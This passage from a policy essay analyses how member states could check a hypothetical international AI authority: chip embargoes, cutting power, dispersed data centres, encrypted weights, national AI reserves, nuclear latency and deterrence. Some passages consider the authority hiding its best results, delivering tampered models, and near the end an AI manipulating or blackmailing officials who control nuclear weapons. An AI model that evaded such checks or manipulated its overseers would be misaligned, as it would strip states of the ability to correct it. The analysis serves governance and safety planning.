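| Cooling | Host states and local water companies | Minutes if the pumps stop, hours or days if only the water supply does | Sealed systems that need little water but more electricity |
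| Sites | Host states | At once, if the host sends in police or troops | New data centres elsewhere, in one to three years |
| Staff | The states whose citizens they are | Days for technicians, months for researchers | AI for research, and later robots for maintenance |

The inputs that members could withdraw fastest are generally those the authority could replace most easily. Host states could cut off a data centre's electricity within a week, but the authority could protect it against the next blackout with generators and a supply of gas. If ASML stopped selling new lithography machines, existing factories would go on making chips, so the authority might notice no effect for a year. After that, it would have to reproduce one of the most complicated machines in the world.

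Halting chip production can take fewer states than shutting down the authority's data centres. A single state can halt production if it is the only source of an essential input, but if the data centres are spread across several countries, every host must cut the power. Suppose four states each have a one-in-three chance of acting, independently of the others. If each controls a different essential input, the chance that at least one withholds it is about 80 per cent. If each instead hosts a quarter of the data centres, the chance that all four cut the power is about 1 per cent. However, a lone supplier would face the authority's retaliation alone, so it might still want allies before acting.

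### Stocks and flows

AI chips keep working for years after delivery, unlike electricity, which has to arrive continuously. An embargo on new chips would therefore slow the authority's growth without taking away the chips it already had.

Suppose the authority's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its software becomes three times as efficient each year. Its effective inputs, the product of the two, then grow 7.5-fold a year. If members stopped delivering chips, better software would still triple the effective inputs in the first year, minus whatever the authority lost as old chips failed.

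| Year | Effective inputs with new chips | No new chips | No new chips, and a tenth of the old ones fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 56 | 9 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 422 | 27 | 20 |

After three years, a complete embargo makes the authority's inputs about 16 times smaller than they would have been without it, or 21 times smaller if chips wear out, though they still grow.

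These rates are illustrative, but they are close to some published estimates. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months implies yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Belfield thought the largest training run could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030, or about 3.7-fold a year from GPT-4's release in 2023. That is faster than 2.5-fold, but it describes single training runs, not all the chips a developer owns. An embargo would probably slow software progress as well, because researchers test their ideas on the same chips. If efficiency only doubled each year, the authority's inputs would grow 8-fold in three years instead of 27-fold.

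Belfield argues that companies cannot protect themselves by stockpiling chips, because each generation soon goes out of date and a company that stops buying can no longer compete at the frontier. This assumes that the company has competitors. If the members had all given up frontier AI, an authority without new chips would keep its lead over them. To reduce that lead, they would have to use the chips they withheld. If they started with a tenth of the authority's compute and equally good software, and their compute grew 2.5-fold a year, they would catch up in about two and a half years. If their software were also only a third as efficient and improved at the same rate as the authority's, they would need almost four years.

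If hosts instead cut power to half of the authority's compute, its effective inputs would halve immediately. At the rates above, the authority could make up the loss in about four months if new chips kept arriving at its remaining sites. If members stopped deliveries too, it would need seven or eight months to recover through better software alone. A partial blackout would therefore give members some time, but the authority could recover.

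If members cut power to every site at once, the authority's AI would stop, however good its software was. But members would also lose the services that AI provided, and a government whose hospitals relied on it might be unable to keep the power off for more than a few days. In that case, the threat to cut power would fail Fishman's third test.

A chip embargo would also be least effective in an intelligence explosion, the scenario that makes people worry most about an authority. Forethought gives the example of an explosion that makes algorithms 100,000 times as efficient within a year. If compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold, effective inputs would grow 250,000-fold without an embargo and 100,000-fold with one. Members facing growth like that would need to cut off the authority's electricity quickly.

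### What happened when states withheld supplies

The American embargo on China is the longest test of a technology embargo against a major AI power. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of the machines for making them. In April 2025 the United States also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but reversed this in July. In December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips, to give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers more customers.

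Fishman attributes the American reversals to two camps. One wants to slow China's progress by denying it chips now. The other wants China to become dependent on American chips, which would make a later threat to withdraw them more powerful. Members of an AI authority would have the same choice. If they wanted to deter the authority from abusing its power, they would keep it dependent on their chips and threaten to withdraw them only if needed. But if they thought it would soon be able to make its own chips, they would be tempted to cut it off while doing so would still weaken it, for the same reason that declining states are tempted to fight early.

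Chinese developers have made do with fewer and weaker chips, and their best open-weight models are only months behind the leading American ones. China has taken much longer to replace the foreign machines used to make advanced chips. The Netherlands has never let ASML send an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. For lithography, "years" now seems more likely, although a prototype is still far from a factory that can compete with TSMC.

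China's restrictions on rare earths had a much faster effect. After the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By May, a magnet shortage had forced Ford to close a plant in Chicago for about a week. The two governments agreed on a framework deal in June. *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, describes the deal as the point at which the United States began to experience the kind of pressure it had long put on others. China announced far broader controls in October, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce. In return, the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export restriction of its own.

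These restrictions cost China very little, because it earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would reduce US output by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. The United States has responded by investing in domestic mining and magnet production and by seeking other suppliers, but substitutes are arriving slowly. A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to begin production. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, hopes to break China's hold on the supply chain within two years.

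Both cases suggest that states give way sooner when they lose something their factories use up every week. China could keep running the chips it had already bought, but carmakers without magnets soon had to stop production. Like China, an AI authority could keep running the chips it already had, unless members could withhold something its data centres consumed continuously.

Small countries can also have leverage of this kind. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes. It struck only a few ships, with fairly cheap drones and missiles, which was enough to keep other Gulf states' tankers away while tankers carrying Iranian oil went through. Analysts had assumed that Iran would not close the strait because its own oil had to pass through it. Energy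 prices soared, and Fishman writes that this forced the United States to change its war aims. Members of an AI authority would similarly do best if they could stop deliveries to its data centres without stopping deliveries to their own companies, which would be difficult if both used the same chips.

Threats also prompt others to prepare. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States cut Russian companies off from parts of its financial system. China was not a target, but the following year it launched its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. Fishman describes it as insurance that China could expand in a crisis. He advises against tightening restrictions gradually because the target adapts after each step. An authority that heard members discussing an embargo would likewise have good reason to start buying spare parts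 and generators.

### Spreading the plants in 1946

The founders of an international authority can give its members leverage by choosing where to put its property. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American study that proposed an international monopoly on dangerous atomic work, included a plan to do this. The report said a nation might one day try to seize the reactors, separation plants and stockpiles on its territory. It said the Atomic Development Authority probably could not defend its plants against the host, and described a United Nations guard as little more than a token.

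*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed instead to write a "strategic balance" into the charter by spreading the plants among nations. If one nation seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants within their own borders and need not be at a disadvantage. Security would therefore come before economics in deciding which countries got a plant. Each host country could then choose the site and use the plant's electricity.

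The balance also depended on how long a nation that seized plants would need to make weapons. To lengthen that time, the authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it reasonably could and, where possible, "denature" them, making them unsuitable for bombs without further work. The consultants thought the nation would then need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and other nations could use that time to prepare.

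The plan would have begun without a strategic balance, because the American plants at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos already existed and comparable ones elsewhere would take years to build. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during those years, the United States would be in a favourable position. Other countries would have had to accept the risk of such a collapse. Nobody tested the strategic balance, because the negotiations failed before any plant changed hands.

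### Half the data centres abroad

Forethought would put half of its project's compute in the United States and the other half in other founding countries. It wants a large share in the United States partly to persuade Washington to join, and partly because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand than in other likely founding countries. The division protects the other founders against the United States much as the strategic balance of 1946 would have, but it is far less even. If the eight other founders had equal shares, each would host about 6 per cent of the compute. They could match an American seizure only by acting together. Any one of them that seized its own data centres would face the other 94 per cent.

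The founders would also have less time to respond to a seizure than under the atomic plan. Making bombs after seizing a reactor would have taken time, but whoever seized a data centre with a working copy of the authority's AI could use it the same day. Forethought's counterpart to denaturing is to encrypt the model weights so that six of the nine founders would have to unlock them together. A host that sent in troops might therefore get only the buildings and the chips.

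A model's weights are harder to protect while it is running than while it is stored, because the chips need them in a usable form. The authority would have to rely on secure hardware to hide the weights from whoever controlled the building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat leading chipmakers' protections with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A host government would have that access and far more money.

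Even if the weights stayed secret, seizing the buildings would give the host enough compute to become a serious AI power, though not to match the authority. Suppose the project owned the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips and one host seized 6.25 per cent of them, or 1.25 million. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The host could then train a model of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, in a little over three weeks. A run of 10^29 FLOP, which Belfield thought possible by 2030, would take it more than six years, while the whole project could finish one in about five months.

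A host that seized the chips might not be able to use them. Belfield describes proposed hardware that would stop a chip from working properly without regular approval from another party, or that would let a large training run start only once several parties had agreed. If a group of members controlled these approvals, a lone host would gain little from seizing the chips. If the authority's leaders controlled the approvals, members would lose much of the protection they expected from having the chips on their territory.

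A government may gain little by taking over part of a supply chain, as the Netherlands found in 2025. That autumn it assumed emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but packaged most of its chips in China, and the Chinese government blocked exports of the packaged chips. Within weeks, carmakers were running short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended its emergency order.

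A host that seized the compute on its territory but could not use the authority's AI could still keep the authority from using that compute, and could offer to return it in exchange for concessions. For most hosts, this would be the main benefit of a seizure. They could get nearly the same result by cutting off the electricity, which is easier to reverse and less likely to start a conflict.

The United States would gain much more from seizing its half. The consultants of 1946 distinguished a monopoly on facilities from one on knowledge, and expected international control to end both. Forethought's plan divides the facilities but would contract development to one or more companies, and the three it gives as examples, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all American or American-owned. So even without the weights, the United States would have half of the chips and many of the people who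 knew how to train the model again. The other founders could reduce this advantage by insisting that their own researchers work on every part of the project.

### Leverage inside and outside the consortium

Forethought raises the possibility of a multilateral project that includes the whole chip supply chain, which would leave outsiders with little to withhold. But its list of founders excludes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, in the hope that China will be more willing to join. Taiwan could join later, but until then it would be an outsider with more leverage than most members. China would keep its hold on rare earths for as long as it stayed out.

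Suppliers keep their leverage when they join the project. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could still refuse to deliver machines, materials or memory, regardless of their voting power. The eight smaller founders would each hold, on average, less than 2 per cent of the equity, but the Netherlands could still decide whether anyone got a new EUV machine, even if it lost every board vote.

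The treaty could also weaken these suppliers if it committed them to reserving their most advanced products for the project. Before the project exists, they can threaten to sell to China instead, as Forethought points out. Under that commitment, they would have only one customer for those products. A break with the project would then cost ASML most of its income from its best machines, which by Hirschman's reasoning would reduce Dutch power over the authority. Suppliers would have more power if the treaty let them keep other buyers.

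Members would also have to consider what else they needed from the authority's most powerful member. Belfield thinks that American allies could threaten to start their own joint project, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But he doubts that the threat is fully credible, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China. South Korea might be able to stop deliveries of memory chips but be unwilling to do so if American troops might leave.

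If the authority's own leaders usurped power, all of its members could cut it off, and together they would control nearly everything in the table. If the United States captured the authority, the other members could switch off the half of the data centres outside American territory. The United States could keep using the other half, so the other members would lose their best chance of stopping the AI quickly. They would still control machines, materials and most of the memory, and could use that control to slow the growth of the AI's compute over several years.

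Members would keep their leverage only as long as the authority depended on them. Suppose its stocks of some part would last 18 months and it would need 60 months to make a substitute. An embargo would then leave it without the part for 42 months. If it built up 60 months of stocks, or if its AI helped it develop the substitute in 18 months, the embargo would cause no shortage. Better AI could greatly shorten the design work, but the authority would still have to build factories, test materials and learn to make parts reliably. It would also have to do much of this on the territory of members who could see what it was building.

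The founders could slow this process by treating spare parts and fuel as the consultants of 1946 treated bomb material. The charter could limit the authority to, for example, six months of spare parts and a week of backup fuel, and forbid it to own chip factories or power stations. Inspectors could check these limits much more easily than they could judge an AI model's capabilities. But the authority would also be more vulnerable to a member that cut off supplies for selfish reasons, which would give its managers a reasonable argument for relaxing the limits whenever a delivery was late.

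## National capacity that members keep

If members could no longer cut off the authority's supplies, they might still resist it with their own forces and technology. James Madison made a similar argument in *Federalist No. 46* in 1788, in reply to critics of the proposed American constitution who feared that a federal government would raise an army and crush the states. He estimated that a country could keep at most a hundredth of its people in a standing army, which would give the federal government no more than 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. The states could oppose them with nearly half a million militiamen, led by officers from their own ranks and by governments they trusted.

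Even in Madison's time, numbers alone were a doubtful defence. Madison argued from the recent war against Britain that armed citizens could resist regular troops. But *On Standing Armies and Militias*, a commentary on the Federalist essays, says that American militias could not match British professionals, and that the essays themselves concede that only a professional army can defeat another professional army.

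Madison also assumes that force needs many willing people. A government with 30,000 soldiers has to feed them, recruit them from the states it wants to subdue, and hope they obey. Automation weakens all these constraints. The size of an automated army depends more on factories and energy than on population, and machines can be built to attack their operators' home towns. If machines let each federal soldier do the work of 17 militiamen, the states' greater numbers would no longer give them an advantage. An AI authority would start without such an army and might need years to build one. Madison thought it absurd that the states would keep supplying a hostile army as it grew, but members of an AI authority might do so, because each new data centre would also improve the services they were buying.

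Members could automate their own forces too, but only with technology they had kept or could obtain without the authority's permission.

### Five kinds of reserve

Retained national capacity means the chips, expertise, models or forces that member states keep outside the authority's control. The table's entries are inferences, and its times are rough guesses.

| What members keep | What it could do in a crisis | How soon | Main weakness |
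|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Check the authority's claims, restart a national AI programme | Days to check claims, months to restart | Skills fade, and the authority hires the best people |
| Chips in reserve | Run many copies of an old model, or train a new one | Days to run a model, months to train one | They go out of date, and inspectors know where they are |
| Older or delayed models | Replace the authority's AI in hospitals and ministries, help with research and defence | Days, if chips and staff are ready | They fall behind, and the authority may have tampered with them |
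| Independent defensive systems | Keep power grids, banks and communications working during a cyberattack | At once | They must keep up with new kinds of attack |
| Conventional forces | Guard or seize data centres at home, make an occupation costly | Hours to weeks | Their weapons may run on the authority's software |

Staff are probably the easiest reserve to lose without noticing. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more of a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew it had retired or left, so production took years longer than planned. A member that kept an AI institute but never let it train a large model could lose expertise in the same way and face similar delays when it needed to train one.

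The rule for how many chips members keep would affect which members could check the others. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in large AI clusters and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. If every member could keep a tenth of its chips, the United States would have about 108,000 and the other six together 7,900. If every member could keep up to 10,000 chips, the other six together could have as many as 60,000 and the United States 10,000. The second rule would protect much better against an American capture of the authority, which also gives Washington a reason to refuse it.

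Conventional forces would be most useful at home. A host state's troops could occupy a data centre within hours, and the authority would know this before starting a dispute. They could do much less against data centres in other countries, especially those of a leading member with a stronger army. Nuclear arsenals could threaten the authority anywhere, but they raise separate questions about deterrence.

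### Breakout time

A reserve that members must convert before use is useful only if their breakout time (b) is shorter than the time the authority needs to discover the effort (d) and stop it (r). This is the earlier inequality, b < d + r. Defensive systems and armed forces already in service have a breakout time close to zero, while training a rival model takes much longer.

Suppose a member has 100,000 H100s and uses 40 per cent of their theoretical capacity, as in the earlier example of a seized data centre. It could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and one of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. If inspectors noticed either run on its first day and the authority needed two months to respond, the member would have time to finish the smaller run but only about a fifth of the larger one.

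If the member had to build the data centre first, it would probably be too late for either. Finke notes that the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre is 12 months. Finke therefore recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an agreement to limit AI, so that signatories could withdraw in time to stay ahead of an outside state that had started building. A member that obeyed such a rule and started building only after it had left would have given the authority four months' warning, so d in the inequality would be minus four months.

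The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave members almost no capacity to break out. The 16 H100s it allows outside monitored facilities would need about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest the draft permits. A member might have many more chips in monitored facilities, but inspectors with constant physical access would immediately see any misuse. The limits are meant to prevent anyone from breaking out. If the same rules protected a monopoly, members would have to rely on other kinds of reserve.

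Keeping trained models avoids most of the delay. A government with the weights, enough chips and competent staff could have an old model running within days, possibly before the authority had decided how to respond.

### Old models and a right to newer ones

An old model falls behind as the authority improves its own. Suppose the authority's capability doubles every four months. If the members' best model is L months older than the authority's, the authority is ahead by a factor of

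2^(L/4).

Members that kept only the models they had at the founding would be 64 times behind after two years, because the authority would have doubled its capability six times. If they instead had a right to every model once it was twelve months old, they would never be more than 8 times behind. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the authority honoured that right for two years and then stopped.

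| Months since the founding | Stock frozen at the founding | Right to models twelve months old | The same right, broken after month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times behind | 8 times behind | 8 times behind |
| 24 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 36 | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 8 | 512 |

The right of access is therefore much more useful than the original stock, but only while the authority honours it. Once deliveries stop, the newest model that members hold falls behind just as fast as the original stock. An authority preparing to abuse its power could begin by delivering a model late and blaming a safety review.

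The founders could make the right harder to violate by giving members each model in encrypted form on the day the authority began to use it. A group of members would hold the keys and could unlock the model after twelve months, or immediately if the authority stopped delivering. Members would then be level with the authority on the day of a break, and behind by a factor of 8 a year later. They would have to trust one another not to use the keys early, and trust the authority to deliver its actual best model without hidden instructions. The need to check what the authority delivers is one reason members would need their own staff to test the models.

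A right expressed in months also loses value if progress speeds up. If the authority's capability doubled every month, its best system would be 4,096 times as capable as a model twelve months old. The treaty could instead require the authority to release a model whenever its best system became 8 times as capable. Members would then have to agree on how to measure capability, and the authority would be tempted to hide its best results.

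A capability ratio does not measure relative power. A system that can complete tasks 64 times as long does not make its owner's army 64 times as strong, and members do not have to match it at everything. An old model that can find the weak points in a country's power grid is still useful if engineers fix them before an attack. Older AI can also do serious damage. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. But the ratio could also understate the danger. If only the newest model could break into members' military communications, members could be helpless even if they were only twice as far behind as the year before. Nobody knows how to turn a capability score into m, the multiplier in the earlier inequality for coalitions.

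### Lessons from countries that could build the bomb

The closest historical parallel to an AI reserve is nuclear latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons without having them. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, counted 33 countries that have developed the technology to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which is the hardest step towards a bomb. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

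In 1984 the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that this latent capacity to retaliate would deter aggressors and keep the peace. Members of an AI authority that closed their frontier projects but stayed able to reopen them would rely on similar reasoning. However, the authority would keep the most advanced AI for itself, whereas Schell's plan required everyone to disarm.

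Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) describes three ways latency might deter an attack. A country can threaten to build a bomb if another state attacks it, threaten to build one and use it, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. A member of an AI authority could similarly threaten to start a rival project, or leave the authority unsure whether it had begun one.

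A threat to build a bomb can't deter an enemy that expects to win the war before the bomb is ready. Building a bomb would also hurt the country that does it, so others may not believe the threat. And the preparations may provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which states seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants to stop it from getting a bomb. Fuhrmann argues that latency can still deter if the country can make bomb material, has a great deal at stake, and convinces others that it is not racing to build a weapon.

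His statistical evidence supports the last of these conditions. He compared how rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them acquired the technology. The rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least six years if that state was not racing for a bomb, and 10 to 32 per cent less similar if it was. Latent states that held back also had fewer international crises, while those that raced ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

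Other researchers are more sceptical. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark compared measures of nuclear latency with military and bargaining outcomes, and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", in the words of an abstract published by the Rising Powers Initiative. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studied countries that used the threat of building a bomb to win concessions from the United States. He found a "sweet spot" between having too little latency to make the threat believable and having so much that others cannot believe a promise to stop. In a later book on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, he placed the sweet spot around the ability to produce bomb material.

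Iran has since provided the hardest test. By October 2023 it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, although building the weapon would have taken longer. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a case study in the Texas National Security Review, examines how Iran used this ability during the regional war that followed. At first, the risk that Iran would expand its programme probably made the United States more cautious. In the spring and summer of 2024, Iranian officials threatened to build a bomb if Israel crossed certain lines. Israel crossed most of them, and Iran did not build one. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

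According to the case study, Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions and should have been able to deter the attack. In its account, deterrence failed because Iran's programme was advanced enough to frighten its enemies but vulnerable enough that they were tempted to attack it, when Iran had lost much of its air defence and its allies' forces. Israel also had very good intelligence and was probably confident of detecting a dash for the bomb in time to stop it. In terms of the inequality, even a breakout time of months was too long, because d and r were both very short.

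In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to benefit from nuclear latency, since few people suspect them of secretly building a bomb.

This evidence is too weak to settle whether latency deters. Votes at the United Nations are only loosely related to decisions about war, and statistical adjustment may be unable to remove every difference between states that choose restraint and states that race. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) wrote that very little was known about latency, and Iran is a single case. But Fuhrmann and his critics agree that seeming to race for a bomb endangers a state, and Iran's experience fits this. A member of an AI authority would therefore be safer with a reserve that was declared, allowed by the treaty and well defended than with a secret project that inspectors might find half-finished.

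The comparison with nuclear weapons overstates the value of AI reserves in one respect. A state's first atomic bomb is enormously destructive even if its enemy has thousands of better ones, but a member's first rival AI model might be nearly useless if the authority had improved its own systems during the months the member spent training it.

### Could middle powers build a reserve together?

Abecassis and colleagues want "AI bridge powers" to develop frontier models together and depend less on the United States and China. Bridge powers are countries with substantial AI talent and resources but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues do not discuss an authority with a monopoly, but their proposed partnership is the most detailed plan for the kind of capacity that members might want to keep.

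Staying at the frontier of AI will soon cost more than most governments spend on all research, according to projections presented with a warning that they have significant limitations.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Largest computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

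These are the costs of one training run and one cluster, and a leading developer may need several a year. The true costs could also be much higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

A reserve could be cheaper because it would not have to be at the frontier. In 2028, repeating the largest run of 2027 would cost at most $2.8 billion, less than half the $6.6 billion for a frontier run. Repeating the largest run of 2026 would cost at most $1.1 billion, about a sixth as much as a frontier run. If capability doubled every four months, the frontier system would be 8 times as capable as a reserve one year behind and 64 times as capable as one two years behind.

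The European Union plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips. If all five worked together and their chips were only as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days, or 72 days if one host country withdrew its share. This would be a serious reserve, though connecting data centres in different countries is harder than the calculation assumes. It would still be small beside the American industry, whose companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The EU's commitments are worth a little over €20 billion, according to the blueprint.

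Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as evidence that developers can come close to the frontier for less money. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of these researchers left those countries long ago for higher salaries in California and may not return.

American companies would supply most of the partnership's chips, as the blueprint acknowledges, but an embargo would not disable chips already installed unless they needed regular approval to run. Rented computers would be a much worse reserve, because their owner could cut off access as soon as a crisis began.

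Switzerland and South Korea both have staff who know how to train large AI models, but neither country could rival an authority with the combined resources of the leading AI companies. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights that they trained on a public supercomputer. The run took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so Switzerland could repeat it under Forethought's limit but not under Scher and colleagues'. South Korea has been running a contest to develop a national AI model, and in January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's entry used components from a Chinese model. South Korea also arranged in October 2025 to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips for its government and large companies, so it may soon have enough to train a very capable model.

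An authority's founding treaty would also forbid the partnership's main activity, because only the authority could train models at the frontier. The partnership could still train a new model below the limit every year to keep its staff in practice. Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership would be worth having even if it never reached the frontier, because it would bring researchers home and give governments people who understand advanced AI. Those may be the most important benefits for a reserve. If middle powers waited until after signing the treaty to start the partnership, they would have no teams or data centres to keep.

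### The danger of restarting the race

The main drawback of this kind of insurance is that members able to check the authority could also restart the race it was created to end. Waltz made this objection to Schell's plan, predicting that latent nuclear powers would hurry to arm for fear that another would do so first. If six members could each train a frontier model within two months, each would have to worry about the other five as well as the authority. A false rumour about one of them could lead all six to start training, and in their hurry they would probably take fewer safety precautions.

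Defenders of a reserve can reply that members do not need the ability to train frontier models. A team that protects the power grid gives nobody a reason to race, and a government with year-old models cannot overtake the authority just by running them. Limiting the reserve in this way reduces the danger but does not remove it, because chips that run an old model can also help to train a new one, and attackers can use the same software that helps engineers find and fix security flaws. The founders could limit how many chips each member kept, but a limit low enough to rule out a race might leave members able to run their old models for only a few essential services.

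## Mutual vulnerability between the authority and its members

A member that could neither cut off the authority's supplies nor match its AI might still be able to threaten enough harm to make the authority leave it alone. The two would be mutually vulnerable if each could do unacceptable harm to the other even after being struck first.

Mutual vulnerability differs from dependence. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, the authority would grow more slowly but keep everything it already had, whereas nuclear retaliation destroys what an enemy already has. Mutual vulnerability also does not require equal strength. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' 2025 collection, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, 2 per cent of China's and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.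 Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally.

Fearon compares a conventional conflict to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome, and an intense crisis between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

A small calculation shows how a weak state can deter a strong one. Suppose an attacker would gain G from a successful attack and lose L if the victim retaliated, which would happen with probability q. The attack is not worthwhile if

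qL > G.

If the attacker's gain from victory (G) is 10 and its loss from retaliation (L) is 1,000, a 2 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. But if victory would bring permanent world domination, which the attacker values at 500, the chance of retaliation must exceed 50 per cent. Members would therefore need a more reliable deterrent against an authority that expected victory to bring it permanent domination.

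### The case that nuclear deterrence survives

Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, even if the AI is far more capable than people. His argument has five steps:

1. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.
2. To escape this threat, the enemy must destroy nearly all the weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them on the way.
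3. Either task requires thousands of machines, programs and people to work as planned the first time, because nobody can rehearse it at full scale.
4. The defender can make the task harder by hiding weapons, adding decoys, moving them at random, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, or preparing to deliver some weapons without missiles.
5. Even a state with far better AI could therefore not be confident of escaping retaliation, so it could not safely invade a nuclear state or coerce it over a vital interest.

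The difficulty of the third step is easy to underestimate. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher, there would be about a one-in-ten risk that at least one survived.

The launchers' chances of firing might not be independent, because an attacker might be able to stop them all at once by disabling the command system. Fearon expects this effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

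The attacker also could not check its own estimate of success. An AI system might calculate a 99.9 per cent chance, but there are no past first strikes to test the calculation against. Simulations rest on many assumptions, and leaders would find it hard to tell a better forecast from a misleading one. Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers, and that a defender can make it arbitrarily harder with decoys. In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubted that AI would end mutual assured destruction.

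### Why it might not survive

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think nuclear arsenals have already become easier to destroy. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they calculated that an American land-based missile warhead had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 74 per cent in 2017. For submarine-launched warheads, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. They also argued that better sensors were making mobile weapons harder to hide. These are calculations rather than results of attacks, and a strike that destroys 80 per cent of an arsenal is still a disaster for the attacker. But the calculations show that arsenals can become more vulnerable even without AI.

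Fearon argues that threatened states respond. After the United States withdrew in 2002 from a treaty limiting missile defences, Russia developed nuclear delivery systems that such defences could not stop. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that President Putin announced in 2018.

Sixteen years was soon enough because American missile defences were improving slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the greatest advantage of a state with sole control of superintelligence would be developing and fielding one breakthrough after another faster than its rivals. They think such a state might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. If an authority could deploy a new way of finding submarines within a year, and members needed ten years to respond, members would be exposed for most of a decade.

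It might even do so without a fight, for example by manipulating or blackmailing the officials who control the weapons. Fearon considers such an ability fanciful, but admits he is not sure what anyone could do about an AI that had it. He objects that if we can credit AI with any power that physics allows, no policy can help and discussion becomes pointless. The objection is fair, but AI could be dangerous here without perfect mind control, because officials who consulted the authority's AI every day would give it many chances to influence them.

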